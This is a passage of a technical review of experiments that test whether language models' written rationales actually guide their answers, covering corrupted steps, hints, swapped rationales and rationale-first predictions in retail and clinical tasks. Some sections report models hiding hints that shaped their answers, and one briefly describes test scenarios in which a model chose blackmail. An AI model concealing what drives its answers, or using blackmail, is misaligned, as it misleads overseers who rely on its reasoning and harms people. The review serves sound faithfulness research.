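| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama each propagated errors more often on the sets where they were less accurate. The DeepSeek model propagated few errors even where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to its training, which encourages it to check its own work. But they altered only the steps that this model writes after its thinking section, when it has probably already reached an answer.

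The comparison between sets has a flaw, because the easiest set was also the only one with altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of alteration on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, one of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. These are Gemma's rates of error propagation:

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

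They then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of alteration. These percentages probably understate the importance of the kind of alteration, because on multistep arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers more than three times as often as false statements did. The statistical model also treats multistep arithmetic as the hardest level, although false statements propagated less often there than in BIG-Bench Hard as a whole.

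Results within MMLU are better evidence because every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of false statement throughout. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, and in 52.2% on college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate.

Even here, any wrong final answer counts as error propagation, whether or not it follows from the altered step. The interruption itself might confuse a model that was already near the limit of its ability. Jia and Mu found that words from the altered step reappeared more often when the answer was wrong, but on BIG-Bench Hard the rate was only 1.7%, compared with 0.8% when the model bypassed the step.

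The automatic scoring also marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. Two people checked 500 continuations, including a random sample of 60. In that sample, they found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found it in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases, so the trend remained but was weaker.

### Predicting the behaviour from inside the network

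Jia and Mu trained classifiers on Gemma's internal activations around the altered step. The best ones predicted error propagation with 86.2% accuracy and bypass with 79.4%. For bypass, that is about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

These figures depend heavily on the labels. Jia and Mu first labelled the three behaviours with keyword rules, and a classifier distinguished them with 99.9% accuracy. It had mostly learned to recognise the kind of alteration, because the rules treated each kind differently. With labels from an LLM judge, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The judge's labels also varied with the wording of its instructions. Among continuations that ended correctly, the share it labelled bypass rather than self-correction ranged from 4% to 89%.

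Jia and Mu also tried to change whether Gemma follows an altered step by adding the activation pattern for error propagation, or its opposite, while the model wrote. This had no reliable effect in 11,556 runs. A combination of eight patterns changed the outcome in 14 of 57 error-propagating cases at the strongest setting. The activations therefore help to predict whether Gemma will follow an altered step, but the patterns they found do not seem to control it.

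### Influence that the rationale does not disclose

Other experiments leave the rationale alone and put a hint in the question, as Turpin and colleagues did with the position of the correct option. If the hint changes the answer, researchers check whether the rationale mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, and an answer key obtained without permission.

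Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and an LLM judge classified the rationale as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, at 35.5% for the claim about an earlier choice and 79.4% for the stolen answer key. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% using the judge and 97.3% using a procedure that began by matching keywords.

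Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a hint can influence a model's answer through its rationale even if the rationale never mentions the hint. In one example, they asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin from moving, and answered no. When the hint was that a professor favoured "yes", the model wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes. It never mentioned the professor, but the hint seems to have changed which claims it made.

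They measured this influence with the mediation formulas above, replacing the mean score with the probability of the hinted option. They took rationales that did not mention the hint and placed them after the question without the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

The share of the effect that passed through the rationale varied with the hint and the model. With the professor's opinion, the direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, though the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two of the three sets and the direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma-3-4B on two. The direct effect was usually larger when tags in the prompt revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. For Qwen3-32B,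 a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, so the rationale made the hinted option less likely.

Part of the indirect effect may come from copying. The sample rationales that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer, and a model that reads "the answer is: A) Yes" can repeat it without using the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Thought Branches*. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint had misled a reasoning model, and the model had not mentioned the hint. They cut each rationale after every sentence, added each resulting opening to a version of the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the openings grew longer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the rationale. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which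 often introduces a second thought, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

Disclosure and mediation can therefore give opposite results for the same rationale, as can faithfulness and guidance. A rationale may raise the score without mentioning the other teacher's 5, or mention it and have no effect. Young's rates measure how often the rationale would alert a reader to the hint, not how often the rationale guided the answer.

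Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that many rationales omit a hint because they are incomplete, not because they misrepresent the reasoning. When they sampled 16 rationales from Gemma-3-4B, at least one acknowledged the professor almost 90% of the time. This evidence is weak, because their LLM judge wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11% of cases where human readers found none. If those errors were independent, the judge would report at least one acknowledgement about 85% of the time even if none of the 16 rationales contained one. However, sampling more rationales made little difference for the tags and the black squares, so the judge may have made fewer errors with those hints.

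### Limits of altering a rationale

Copying can also distort truncation and corruption tests. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked GSM8K solutions, which end with a line stating the answer. This cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points. When he removed the answer line but kept the rest of the solution, the same corruption cut accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original drop had come from the answer line. When he attached a wrong answer line to correct reasoning, models with 7 billion parameters almost always gave that wrong answer, but one with 14 billion did so 30% of the time and one with 32 billion about 1%.

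A rationale for a rating may state the score, as in "overall, this is a 3". Changing that line would probably change the model's rating, but this would not show that the rationale's comments on the evidence or on the sentences had any effect.

Altering a rationale can also make its guidance look weaker than it is, because the model would not have written the new text itself. Macar and colleagues tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns into its rationale. Sentences written by hand or taken from other rationales hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning, sampled from the model at that point in its own rationale, had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. Jia and Mu's false statements are also text the model would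 not have written itself, though they resemble errors it might find in a retrieved document or a tool's output.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret because the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have found and repaired the error, in which case the text did affect what it wrote next. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separates these possibilities by hiding the question when the model gives its answer. If the answer is still correct, the model must have used the rationale to recover from the error. Truncation has a similar problem, because a model may work out the answer again from the remaining text, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) points out. If researchers delete an idea, the model may also write it again later. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer appeared, and found that statements of a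 plan were hard to remove but that removing them had large effects.

For ratings, the greatest limitation is that nearly all these experiments count changes in a discrete answer. The essay from earlier had probabilities of 5%, 10%, 40%, 35% and 10% for the scores from 1 to 5. If a corrupted rationale changed them to 10%, 15%, 45%, 25% and 5%, the most likely score would still be 3, so the test would record no change, even though the mean would fall from 3.35 to 3.00. Conversely, if a 3 and a 4 are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can change the answer and count as much as a large one.

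Jia and Mu altered numbers by adding one, doubling them, or doubling them and adding three, and the rate of error propagation varied by no more than four points within a task. But their scoring also ignored the size of the resulting error, counting a total that was off by one the same as a total that was off by a hundred. A model that predicts a price or a probability might be much more sensitive to the size of the alteration.

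Macar and colleagues came closer to a test for ratings by studying how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They restarted its rationales from each sentence and measured how the probability of a "yes" changed after different kinds of sentences. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified strongly lowered it, and sentences mentioning skills unrelated to the job often did too. Researchers could measure changes in a mean score the same way, to detect shifts too small to change the most likely answer. However, they would need predictions that vary from run to run. Macar and colleagues used only eight prompts, chosen because the model's decisions on them varied.

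## Experiments that give a model a rationale written by or for something else

A model's answer and rationale come from the same network and the same question, so they may agree even if the rationale has no influence on the answer. Researchers can test for influence by giving the model a rationale from another source, such as a different model or a different case. If the prediction changes with the substituted rationale, the rationale must have affected it.

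### Seven models with one another's rationales

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this idea to questions on which people disagree. They used 4,645 items from ChaosNLI, each labelled by 100 people. The MNLI and SNLI parts contain sentence pairs with the same three possible labels as e-SNLI. In the third part, αNLI, people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two sentences better explains what happened in between. ChaosNLI's creators picked ambiguous items, so a good prediction has to match both the most popular human answer and the spread of answers.

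Chen and colleagues had seven open-weight reasoning models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, each write a rationale for every item. They then gave each model's rationales to all seven models as input, asked for an immediate answer, and compared the scores that the reading model gave to the answer options. This produced a grid of 49 results for each measure, with a row for each reading model and a column for each model that wrote the rationales. The diagonal shows the results for models reading their own rationales.

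They split the differences within each grid using analysis of variance. For reading model *i* and rationale source *j*, the result is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average of the whole grid, *a* is the reading model's typical distance from that average, *b* is the rationale source's typical distance from it, and *e* is whatever remains. Squaring and adding up each part gives its share of the variance. Suppose that two reading models have these accuracies (the figures are invented):

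| | Rationales from model 1 | Rationales from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model A | 61% | 69% |
| Reading model B | 62% | 70% |

Changing the rationales moves accuracy by eight points, and changing the reading model moves it by one. Squaring these effects gives 64 and 1, so the rationales account for 64/65, or 98.5%, of the variance.

The real grids gave a similar result for accuracy but a very different one for the rest of the distribution. Each cell below shows the share of variance due to the rationale, followed by the share due to the reading model:

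| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% / 0.1% | 98.6% / 0.2% | 99.4% / 0.1% |
| Distance from the human distribution | 8.7% / 83.3% | 22.2% / 67.7% | 15.2% / 76.9% |
| Ranking of the options | 13.1% / 71.1% | 3.3% / 81.7% | 99.4% / 0.1% |

The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the ranking measure is Spearman correlation with the human ranking. Chen and colleagues attribute "over 80%" of the variance in ranking to the reading model in their abstract, but this is true only on SNLI. On αNLI, the rationale explains nearly all of the variance, because there are only two options and choosing the top one determines the whole ranking.

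These percentages describe differences between rationale sources, not how much a rationale changes a prediction. If all seven sources shifted every model's probabilities by the same large amount, the rationale would explain none of the variance. Each result is also an average over about 1,500 items, so shifts in opposite directions on different items can cancel out. So the 8.7% on MNLI doesn't mean the rationale had little effect on the probabilities for a given item.

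### Copying the answer from the last sentences

The models might have copied their answers from the rationales, as Garcia's smaller models did when he attached a wrong answer line to correct reasoning. Chen and colleagues print rationales that end by stating the answer, with lines such as "So final answer: 'A'" and "Therefore, A is correct". Copying would also explain why accuracy hardly depended on which model read the rationale. If the models had checked the reasoning, we would expect the better ones to catch more errors and score higher.

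Chen and colleagues also cut the rationales into ten parts and measured the results as each part was added, much like the truncation tests on a model's own text. This is the rationale's share of the variance in accuracy:

| Portion of the rationale shown | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3% | 32.4% | 41.7% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 30.6% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 76.2% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 83.5% |
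| 100% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

The rationale's influence rose late, with a jump in the last tenth of the text of 34 points on MNLI, 55 on SNLI and 16 on αNLI. On SNLI the share dipped slightly after the halfway point, although Chen and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic. The rationale's share of the variance in distance rose by less than three points in the last tenth on every dataset. This also fits copying, because a final sentence names the best option but seldom gives the chances of the others.

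Chen and colleagues accept this as a likely explanation but did not test it by removing the final sentences. Their prompt may also have encouraged copying, because it asked for the answer "based on the reasoning so far".

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, gave four weaker models growing portions of rationales from three stronger ones. When the weaker models had to answer immediately on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 64.4% came before that point. However, the weaker models could already answer some of those questions without a rationale, so the rationales don't account for all of the early correct answers.

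The AIME result changed when the weaker models could continue reasoning from the partial text. About 88% of their first correct answers then came before the text stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 cases in which a model failed without help but succeeded after reading part of a rationale that did not yet contain the answer. The text supplied a general approach in about half of these cases and intermediate results in nearly all the others. Here the reasoning in the borrowed text guided the answer, but it did so by changing the rationale that the weaker model wrote next.

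Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, instead removed the answers from rationales for 100 questions that ask for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. Another model deleted every sentence that stated the result. When five models shared an edited rationale, the rate at which they gave the same answer, right or wrong, rose from 25% to 66%.

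The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 10% of the questions correctly without a rationale. It answered 39% correctly with a full rationale from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 26% when the answer sentences were removed, so a little under half of its gain came from those sentences. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when given a rationale from the smallest model, scoring 45% with no rationale and 24% with an edited one.

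This is better evidence that rationales guide predictions than the accuracy figures from Chen and colleagues, and it concerns numbers. But a calculation with its last line deleted may leave the reader only one multiplication to do, whereas comments on an essay leave much more to decide.

### Measuring the distance from human answers

Giving the models a rationale usually brought them closer to the human distribution. When the models were given their own rationales, the distance fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and item set that Chen and colleagues tested, and both exceptions involved Seed-OSS-36B. It also fell for nearly every pairing of a model with another model's rationales. The distance fell even where accuracy also fell. On MNLI, five of the seven models became less accurate after their own rationales. Qwen3-30B, for instance, dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its distance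 from the human distribution shrank from 0.093 to 0.080.

This result depends on how the researchers turned the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. A language model normally uses the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Chen and colleagues divided the logits themselves by their sum:

$$p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k}$$

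They argue that the exponential in softmax can change the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and report that the logits for the answer letters were always positive, typically above 10. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities much more even than the ones the model would use to pick a token. Suppose a rationale changes the logits of three options from 20, 19 and 15 to 20, 15 and 12. The probability of the top option would be as follows:

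| Method | Before the rationale | After the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 73% | 99% |
| Division by the sum | 37% | 43% |
| Softmax at temperature 10 | 40% | 49% |

If 60% of people chose this option, the model would appear to move towards the human answers under division by the sum, but away from them under ordinary softmax. The same rationale can therefore appear to help or to harm, and the reported improvement may not hold for the probabilities the model samples from.

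Dividing by the sum also makes the result depend on the overall level of the logits. In this example, adding 10 to every logit would lower the top option from 43% to 39%, although the softmax probabilities would stay the same. If some models have higher logits overall than others, that difference would count as an effect of the reading model.

As a check, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on MNLI using softmax with a temperature of 10. The rationale's share of the variance in distance rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, and the reading model's share fell from 83.3% to 77.1%. The split between accuracy and distance therefore doesn't depend on dividing by the sum. But a temperature of 10 also makes the probabilities very even, as the table shows, so the check is only weak evidence about ordinary softmax. The ranking results don't have this problem, because none of these methods changes the order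 of the options.

The distribution matters more for ratings than for multiple-choice accuracy. A rationale that ends "overall, this is a 3" could determine the most likely score, but the mean also depends on how much probability the model reading it gives to 2 and 4.

### Giving each case another case's rationale

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction*, predicted the activity of enhancers, short stretches of DNA that help control how strongly genes are expressed. They first converted each sequence into a structured summary of features such as the sites where known proteins may bind. One language model then wrote a seven-step rationale from the summary and assigned an activity level from 0 to 3. A second model received the summary and the rationale, without the line that stated the level, and predicted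 the measured activity, which is a continuous number.

To find out whether the second model used the rationales, Duan and colleagues shuffled them among the test sequences and left the summaries in place. These are the Pearson correlations between predicted and measured activity in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells:

| Input | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Summary and the matching rationale | 0.8246 |
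| Summary alone, with a model trained for direct regression | 0.6886 |
| Summary and another sequence's rationale | 0.0198 |

With 100 test sequences, a correlation of 0.0198 is indistinguishable from zero. The model could no longer make useful predictions after the shuffle, even though its input still included the summary. The summary contained enough information for a correlation of 0.6886, so the model must have been relying on the rationale. A shuffled rationale may also confuse the model by describing binding sites that the summary does not list. Researchers could check this by comparing each prediction with the activity of the sequence for which the rationale was written. A close match would mean the model had followed the shuffled rationale.

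The reliance probably comes from training. Duan and colleagues trained the second model only on matching pairs, so it never had to choose between a summary and a conflicting rationale. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on rationales swapped between unrelated mathematics problems still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problems correctly, although they never wrote a valid rationale. Swapping rationales among the worked examples in a prompt had an intermediate effect in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026). It usually lowered accuracy, by an amount that varied between sets of questions.

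The shuffling test does not show that the rationales describe how any person or model judged the DNA. To create the training rationales, Duan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each sequence's activity level and asked for a mechanistic explanation ending in that level. The model that writes rationales at test time learned to imitate these after-the-fact justifications.

The rest of the rationale may also reveal the level after the line stating it is removed. Six sentences about strong activating sites suggest a high number, and the second model could respond to that tone without using the biology. Consistent with this, the correlation rose to 0.8992 when Duan and colleagues trained a version only on cases where the generated level was correct and tested it on rationales written with knowledge of the true level. They describe the rationales as "heuristic explanations rather than causal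 proofs".

### Arguments written for one side

Judging plausibility is closer to marking an essay than to predicting a laboratory measurement. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions from two collections, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and chose the correct answer and one incorrect answer for each. For each answer, whether correct or not, GPT-4o then had to write one rationale arguing that it was plausible and another arguing that it was not, in at most two sentences each.

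One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its argument against was that people in many households share bedrooms.

People and 17 language models rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues reported OpenAI's models separately, in case they favoured text by GPT-4o. The table shows how the mean ratings on Social IQA differed from ratings given without a rationale:

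| Raters | Correct answer, rationale for | Incorrect answer, rationale for | Correct answer, rationale against | Incorrect answer, rationale against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| Other models | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |

On CommonsenseQA, every shift was in the same direction. When raters saw both rationales, the mean rating of correct answers fell by 0.32 to 0.75 points, depending on the raters and the collection.

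People who read an argument for a correct answer rated that answer lower than people who read no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers wonder whether it is in doubt. But the ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may have contributed to the gap.

Comparing the two rationales avoids this problem and also rules out the mere presence of extra text as the cause. OpenAI's models rated correct answers on Social IQA 4.25 on average after a rationale in favour and 2.28 after one against. People's average ratings were 3.84 and 2.72. The number of words in a rationale had almost no relation to the size of the shift.

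We still can't attribute the whole gap in the models' ratings to the arguments. The prompt described the text as a rationale that "best explains the implausibility" of the answer, or its plausibility, and instructed the models to consider it. A model could have lowered its rating because of this description alone. Testing the models with a neutral description, or with the same description and an irrelevant rationale, would show how much the argument contributed.

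The models in this experiment also received the rationale as an argument to consider, separate from any reasoning of their own. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the more direct intervention of inserting hints into the part of the output where a model writes its reasoning. The hints targeted items that the models otherwise included in more than 99% of their answers. With the hints, Qwen models included these items in less than 15% of answers. DeepSeek-R1 included them in about 26% of answers after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one.

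### Forecasts shared between models

Forecasting systems sometimes exchange rationales to improve their probabilities. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no events, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalises confident errors heavily.

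When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 worked together with the same background information, the log loss of their median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The gain is small, and it is somewhat uncertain because it was the only significant result among four comparisons and Schneider and Schramm did not correct for multiple comparisons.

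The models saw each other's probabilities together with the reasons, so they could have improved by moving towards the group's average without using the reasons. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some groups only the probabilities and others only the reasons.

### Why a model's own rationale may move its score less

A substituted rationale can conflict with the judgement a model would otherwise reach, which the model's own rationale may seldom do. Suppose a model would give the school-day essay a 3 without a rationale, a 4 after reading another model's praise and a 2 after reading another model's criticism. Its score responds to the text it reads. But if its own rationales nearly always support a 3, writing one will rarely change the score.

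Some models change their answers after writing their own rationales. On MNLI, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B rose from 43.7% before its rationale to 67.2% after it, so many of its answers must have changed. For ratings, though, we would need to know how much one model's rationales for the same essay differ, and how much the score changes when researchers swap them. Those rationales may differ much less than the arguments GPT-4o wrote on request for opposite sides.

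## Comparisons of the same model with and without a rationale

Researchers can measure the effect of a model's own rationale by asking the model for the same prediction with and without one, then comparing both predictions with the true outcome. This shows whether writing the rationale made the prediction more accurate, but not which part of the rationale was responsible.

### Three ways to ask about a customer

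Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, ran this comparison on models that predict what shoppers will do. All three work at the Amity Research and Application Center, part of the company Amity Group, and they had also developed the training method for most of the models they tested. Each model received a customer's purchase history and the details of an offer, and predicted whether the customer would act on it. The team obtained the prediction in three ways:

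- For the direct readout, they told the model to answer only YES or NO, and took the probability of YES as a share of the total for the two words.
- For the rationale-first readout, the model wrote two to four sentences in the first person, as if it were the customer. They then added the same request for YES or NO and computed the probability in the same way.
- For the stated probability, the model wrote a number from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict.

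The rationale-first prediction was therefore also a probability. It did worse than the direct readout, but not merely because a sampled "yes" carries less information than a percentage.

All four tasks had recorded outcomes. They covered 2,000 coupon offers at a Southeast Asian grocery chain, 3,120 vouchers from an online shop in the same region, 2,318 cases of a US household receiving a coupon campaign, and 380 cases in which a shop stopped selling a product. The voucher data and the US data are public.

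Most of the models were checkpoints, or saved versions, of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. One was the original, with no training on shopping. The team trained the other four further:

- The multi-task version learned from 91,700 examples of customer decisions and survey answers, without rationales.
- The persona version learned from the answers of about 19,600 invented customers, also without rationales.
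- The rationale version learned from the multi-task examples and another 104,000 in which a first-person rationale came before the decision.
- The in-domain version learned mainly from 4,890 earlier cases in the US data, without rationales.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its interface does not provide token probabilities, so they compared numbers the model wrote before an explanation with numbers it wrote after one.

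### Better rankings from the direct readout

The table gives the AUC for each model. A positive difference means that the direct readout ranked customers better:

| Task | Model | Direct | Rationale first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons | Original | .591 | .613 | −2.2 |
| | Multi-task | .697 | .682 | +1.5 |
| | Persona | .626 | .531 | +9.5 |
| | Rationale | .721 | .584 | +13.7 |
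| Online vouchers | Original | .637 | .612 | +2.5 |
| | Multi-task | .664 | .580 | +8.4 |
| | Persona | .664 | .519 | +14.5 |
| | Rationale | .683 | .558 | +12.5 |
| US campaigns | Original | .786 | .747 | +3.9 |
| | In-domain | .808 | .778 | +3.0 |
| | Rationale | .790 | .698 | +9.3 |
| | GPT-5.5 (number first or last) | .824 | .810 | +1.4 |

The product removals make up a thirteenth cell. After writing rationales, the model put all 380 cases in the same category, so its answers could not rank them. The same model's direct readout had an AUC of .766. The direct readout ranked outcomes better in 12 of the 13 cells, by 1.5 to 14.5 points where the team could compare the two readouts numerically. The exception was the original model on grocery coupons.

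GPT-5.5 had no true direct readout. It may also have done hidden reasoning before writing either number, so its result concerns only the order of the visible text.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues calculate that 12 wins out of 13 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. This assumes the cells are independent, but 11 of the 12 in the table come from versions of one model, and several versions share each set of customers. If we treated each task as one observation, even four wins out of four would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The size of the gaps is better evidence. On the US data, the 95% confidence intervals for all four differences were above zero, and for the rationale version it ran from 6.3 to 12.2 points. These intervals account for the choice of customers, but not for the choice of models or tasks.

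The team concludes that the gap grows with training on the task and when the prediction format differs from the training format. The table supports this only loosely. The persona version, which had learned to answer without a rationale, lost the most. But the rationale version lost at least 9.3 points on every task, even though it was trained to write a rationale first. The in-domain version lost slightly less than the original model on the same data, and the multi-task version lost 1.5 points on one task and 8.4 on another.

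### Moving the decision before the rationale

Kraisingkorn and colleagues also ran a test on the voucher data that changed only the order of the decision and the rationale. The AUC was .736 when the decision came first and .649 when the rationale came first. Text written after a decision cannot influence it, so putting the rationale first must have caused the 8.7-point loss. These figures come from a different set-up than those in the table, where no model exceeded .683 on vouchers. On the full set of 12,480 vouchers, the strongest model's AUC fell from .841 to .775 when an explanation preceded its decision.

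With an empty or neutral passage in place of the rationale, the AUC was .745 or .744, compared with .748 for the ordinary direct readout, so the thinking format did not cause the drop in accuracy. The predictions became less accurate only when the model wrote an actual rationale, which is good evidence that the content of the rationale guided them.

The team calls the rationale a bottleneck and argues that evidence left out of it cannot affect the prediction. This claim is too strong, because the models still had the whole purchase history in their input when they answered. They must have given the history less weight after writing the rationale.

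Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found a similar effect of order in medicine. They trained models to predict from a person's health history whether that person would develop dementia within five years, and tested them on 853 people. These are the AUC values for three training formats:

| Training format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
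|---|---|---|
| Label only | .782 | .771 |
| Rationale, then label | .738 | .676 |
| Label, then the same rationale | .814 | .788 |

Across 504 combinations of training and sampling settings, models trained on the label alone had a mean AUC of .734, compared with .604 for models trained to write a free-form rationale first.

Each format required a separately trained model, so the difference could arise during training as well as during prediction. Su and colleagues suggest a possible cause. The model that wrote the training rationales was given information about who had developed dementia, so during training the label followed a rationale that fitted it. For a new patient, the trained model had to write the rationale without the outcome, and then predict from text that could be wrong.

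A clinical expert rated the training rationales as medically accurate, which Su and colleagues take as evidence that poor rationales were not the cause. But the expert did not rate the rationales that the trained models wrote before their predictions for new patients.

In the retail team's training data, about half of the draft rationales for customers who had not acted gave a reason that was false for that customer. The team removed these by requiring every fact in a rationale to appear in the prompt.

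Without such training, a rationale may make little difference. Before training, the models that Su and colleagues tested had a mean AUC of .552 without a rationale and .563 with one. Both values are close to guessing, so a rationale could not have made the predictions much less accurate. The original Qwen model in the retail study did much better than guessing on the US campaigns without a rationale, and its score fell by 3.9 points with one.

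The effect of order also depends on the model. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that order could change the answers of LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, while Qwen-VL gave the same answer throughout the one example examined. Before fine-tuning, putting the rationale first also made answers harder to extract automatically. Failed extraction can look like lower accuracy, but it cannot explain the gap for the Qwen models in the retail study, because the team added the same request for YES or NO in both cases.

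### What the retail rationales left out

Each retail task had one especially strong predictor. For grocery coupons it was how often the customer had redeemed offers before, and for the US campaigns it was how well the campaign had done in the past. Kraisingkorn and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between this predictor and the model's predictions. They also counted how many rationales began with one of the three most common openings:

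| Task and version | Correlation, direct | Correlation, rationale first | Rationales with a top-three opening | Loss of AUC in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons, rationale | .716 | .305 | 19% | 13.7 |
| US campaigns, rationale | .790 | .456 | 33% | 9.3 |
| US campaigns, in-domain | .739 | .720 | 10% | 3.0 |

The rationale version mentioned the strongest predictor in 17% of its texts about grocery coupons and 0.2% of its texts about US campaigns. It often wrote about price sensitivity instead, regardless of the customer. Shoppers might explain their decisions that way, but their past behaviour was a better predictor of what they would do. The in-domain version often began with the campaign's past results, and its predictions continued to follow them.

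Similarly, the correlation with the customer's past voucher use fell from .52 to .19, while the rationales emphasised measures of activity that predicted almost nothing.

The team reports that both measures rank the accuracy gaps correctly, but only the fall in correlation does so, not the stock openings in the table. The rationale version repeated its openings more often on the US campaigns than on the grocery coupons, yet it lost less accuracy on the US campaigns. Repetition could still do some harm, because customers with nearly identical rationales get nearly identical scores, and the model then cannot rank them.

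The fall in correlation does not establish a cause either. If writing a rationale only added random noise to each prediction, the AUC and the correlation with any strong predictor would both fall, even if the model had not neglected that predictor in particular. The team describes both measures as correlates, and it had individual rationales for only four cells. Researchers could test whether neglect of past redemptions explains the lower AUC by adding a sentence about them to each rationale and checking whether the AUC recovers.

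### Extreme probabilities and lost distinctions

Rationales also pushed many predictions towards certainty. For the rationale version on grocery coupons, 87% of the probabilities after a rationale were below 2% or above 98%, while the direct readout gave a smooth spread. The extra certainty did not reflect extra information, since the rationale-first prediction had an AUC of only .527 for what the direct prediction left unexplained.

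Yet more extreme probabilities did not go with a larger loss of accuracy. On the US campaigns, the original model gave extreme probabilities in 68% of cases, more than the other versions, and lost only 3.9 points. This can happen because AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked. If a rationale changed three predictions from 30%, 50% and 70% to 1%, 50% and 99%, the ranking would be the same. AUC falls only if the rationale changes the order or makes different predictions equal.

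Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, describe how those differences can disappear. They trained models to estimate how relevant a passage is to a search query, using about 386,000 examples labelled as relevant or not. They trained one version on the labels alone and another on the same labels, each preceded by a rationale from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the second version without a rationale by filling its thinking section with a statement that it had finished thinking.

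They measured ranking with NDCG@10, which rewards relevant passages near the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 100. These are the average results for models with 7 billion parameters on two collections, MS MARCO and BRIGHT. The last column gives the share of probabilities between 10% and 90% on one part of MS MARCO:

| Version | MS MARCO | BRIGHT | Intermediate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
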